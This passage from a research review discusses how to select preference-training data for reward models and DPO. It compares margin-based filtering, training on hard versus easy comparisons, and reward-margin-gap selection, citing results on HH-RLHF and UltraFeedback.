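Training on the labels with the most negative margins gave much worse results than random selection in every column, so margins do help identify which labels are useful for training, though they are less reliable for picking out the best ones. On HH-RLHF, selecting the labels with the highest Skywork margins did no better than random selection, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the reward model's unfamiliarity with this kind of data. Selecting by the highest margins from the DPO-trained model worked well on HH-RLHF but did worse than random selection on the summaries. Combining the two sources, so that a low margin from either counted against a label,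 gave win rates of 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7%.

Other studies with a random control found smaller effects. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) estimates how much each training label harms a reward model. Removing the worst 10% of labels from a modified set of Reddit summaries raised performance by at most 1.5% over training on the full set. An approximation of the method that takes less compute identified harmful labels about as well as random selection.

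*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* tested the opposite of cleaning by keeping only the labels that a general reward model contradicts. Combined with a weighting step, this method predicted the preferences of people in particular countries better than training on random subsets of the same size, averaged over three draws. So both removing contradicted labels and keeping only those labels can beat random selection, depending on whose preferences the test measures.

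### The value of hard comparisons

Removing labels with low margins also discards comparisons that are close rather than mislabeled. Gao and colleagues argue that discarding close comparisons itself helps. They measured a comparison's difficulty by its average loss under models that had not trained on it, so difficult comparisons have low or negative margins. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama, far more than flipping labels did. However, the method tended to favor longer responses.

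To test whether the difficult comparisons had wrong labels, researchers flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of comparisons in a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when the model reached them in training, so the researchers concluded that label errors weren't the main cause of the drop. The test is weaker than it looks, because if half of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave just as many wrong.

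Better evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes. A 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. The extra comparisons apparently helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one, which is hard to explain if they were mostly mislabeled. These percentages are approximate because they come from curves fitted to ten runs for each size.

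Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, blame the training method instead. They too found that DPO did worse on UltraFeedback comparisons with smaller differences in rating. When two responses are nearly identical, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the better one. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO only for the easier comparisons. For the 7,387 with a rating difference below 0.5, they trained the model to imitate the chosen response. This combination outperformed ordinary DPO across three benchmarks, so removing the hard comparisons would have discarded good examples.

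Studies differ on how much the cutoff matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and paired them by reward score. Training on pairs with small margins gave poor results, but it never made the model worse than it was before training. The best pairs, with one response about two standard deviations above the average score and one about two below, gave a win rate of 48.2%, roughly three points higher than with the usual way of choosing pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum rating difference from one to five cut the data from 148,764 comparisons to 1,815, yet the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. That study had no run without a minimum, so it can't show whether filtering helped.

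Some researchers prefer to train on hard comparisons. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects the pairs with the smallest margins under a DPO-trained model, and reports better results than other selection methods for both reward models and assistants. This contradicts the results of Deng and colleagues on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, where large DPO margins worked best. But Deng and colleagues' larger experiments gave hard comparisons some support. When an instruction-trained Llama model was trained on a tenth of UltraFeedback, pairs of very similar responses gave it a win rate of 28.2%, compared with 22.7% for random pairs and 26.3% for pairs with the highest reward model margins. For a base model with less training, the highest margins did better (16.6% to 13.9%).

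A comparison can be easy for a reward model and still be hard for the assistant in training, which may resolve part of the conflict. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, select comparisons with the largest values of

$$|\text{reward model's margin}| - |\text{assistant's own margin}|$$

A high value means that the reward model strongly prefers one response while the assistant hardly distinguishes the two, so the assistant can learn from the pair. The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the assistant preferred the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7 and make this look like an excellent training example, but the formula gives 0.7.

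On AlpacaEval 2, training on the top 40% by this measure beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 points for a Gemma model. But a reward model produced all the labels in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that the formula can separate human mistakes from unusual tastes.

Selecting for large margins can also discard excellent responses, a drawback that none of these measures capture. Two excellent answers to the same question will usually have similar scores, so the filter can remove both. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows mathematically that DPO can't reliably promote excellent responses if the data contains too few of them.
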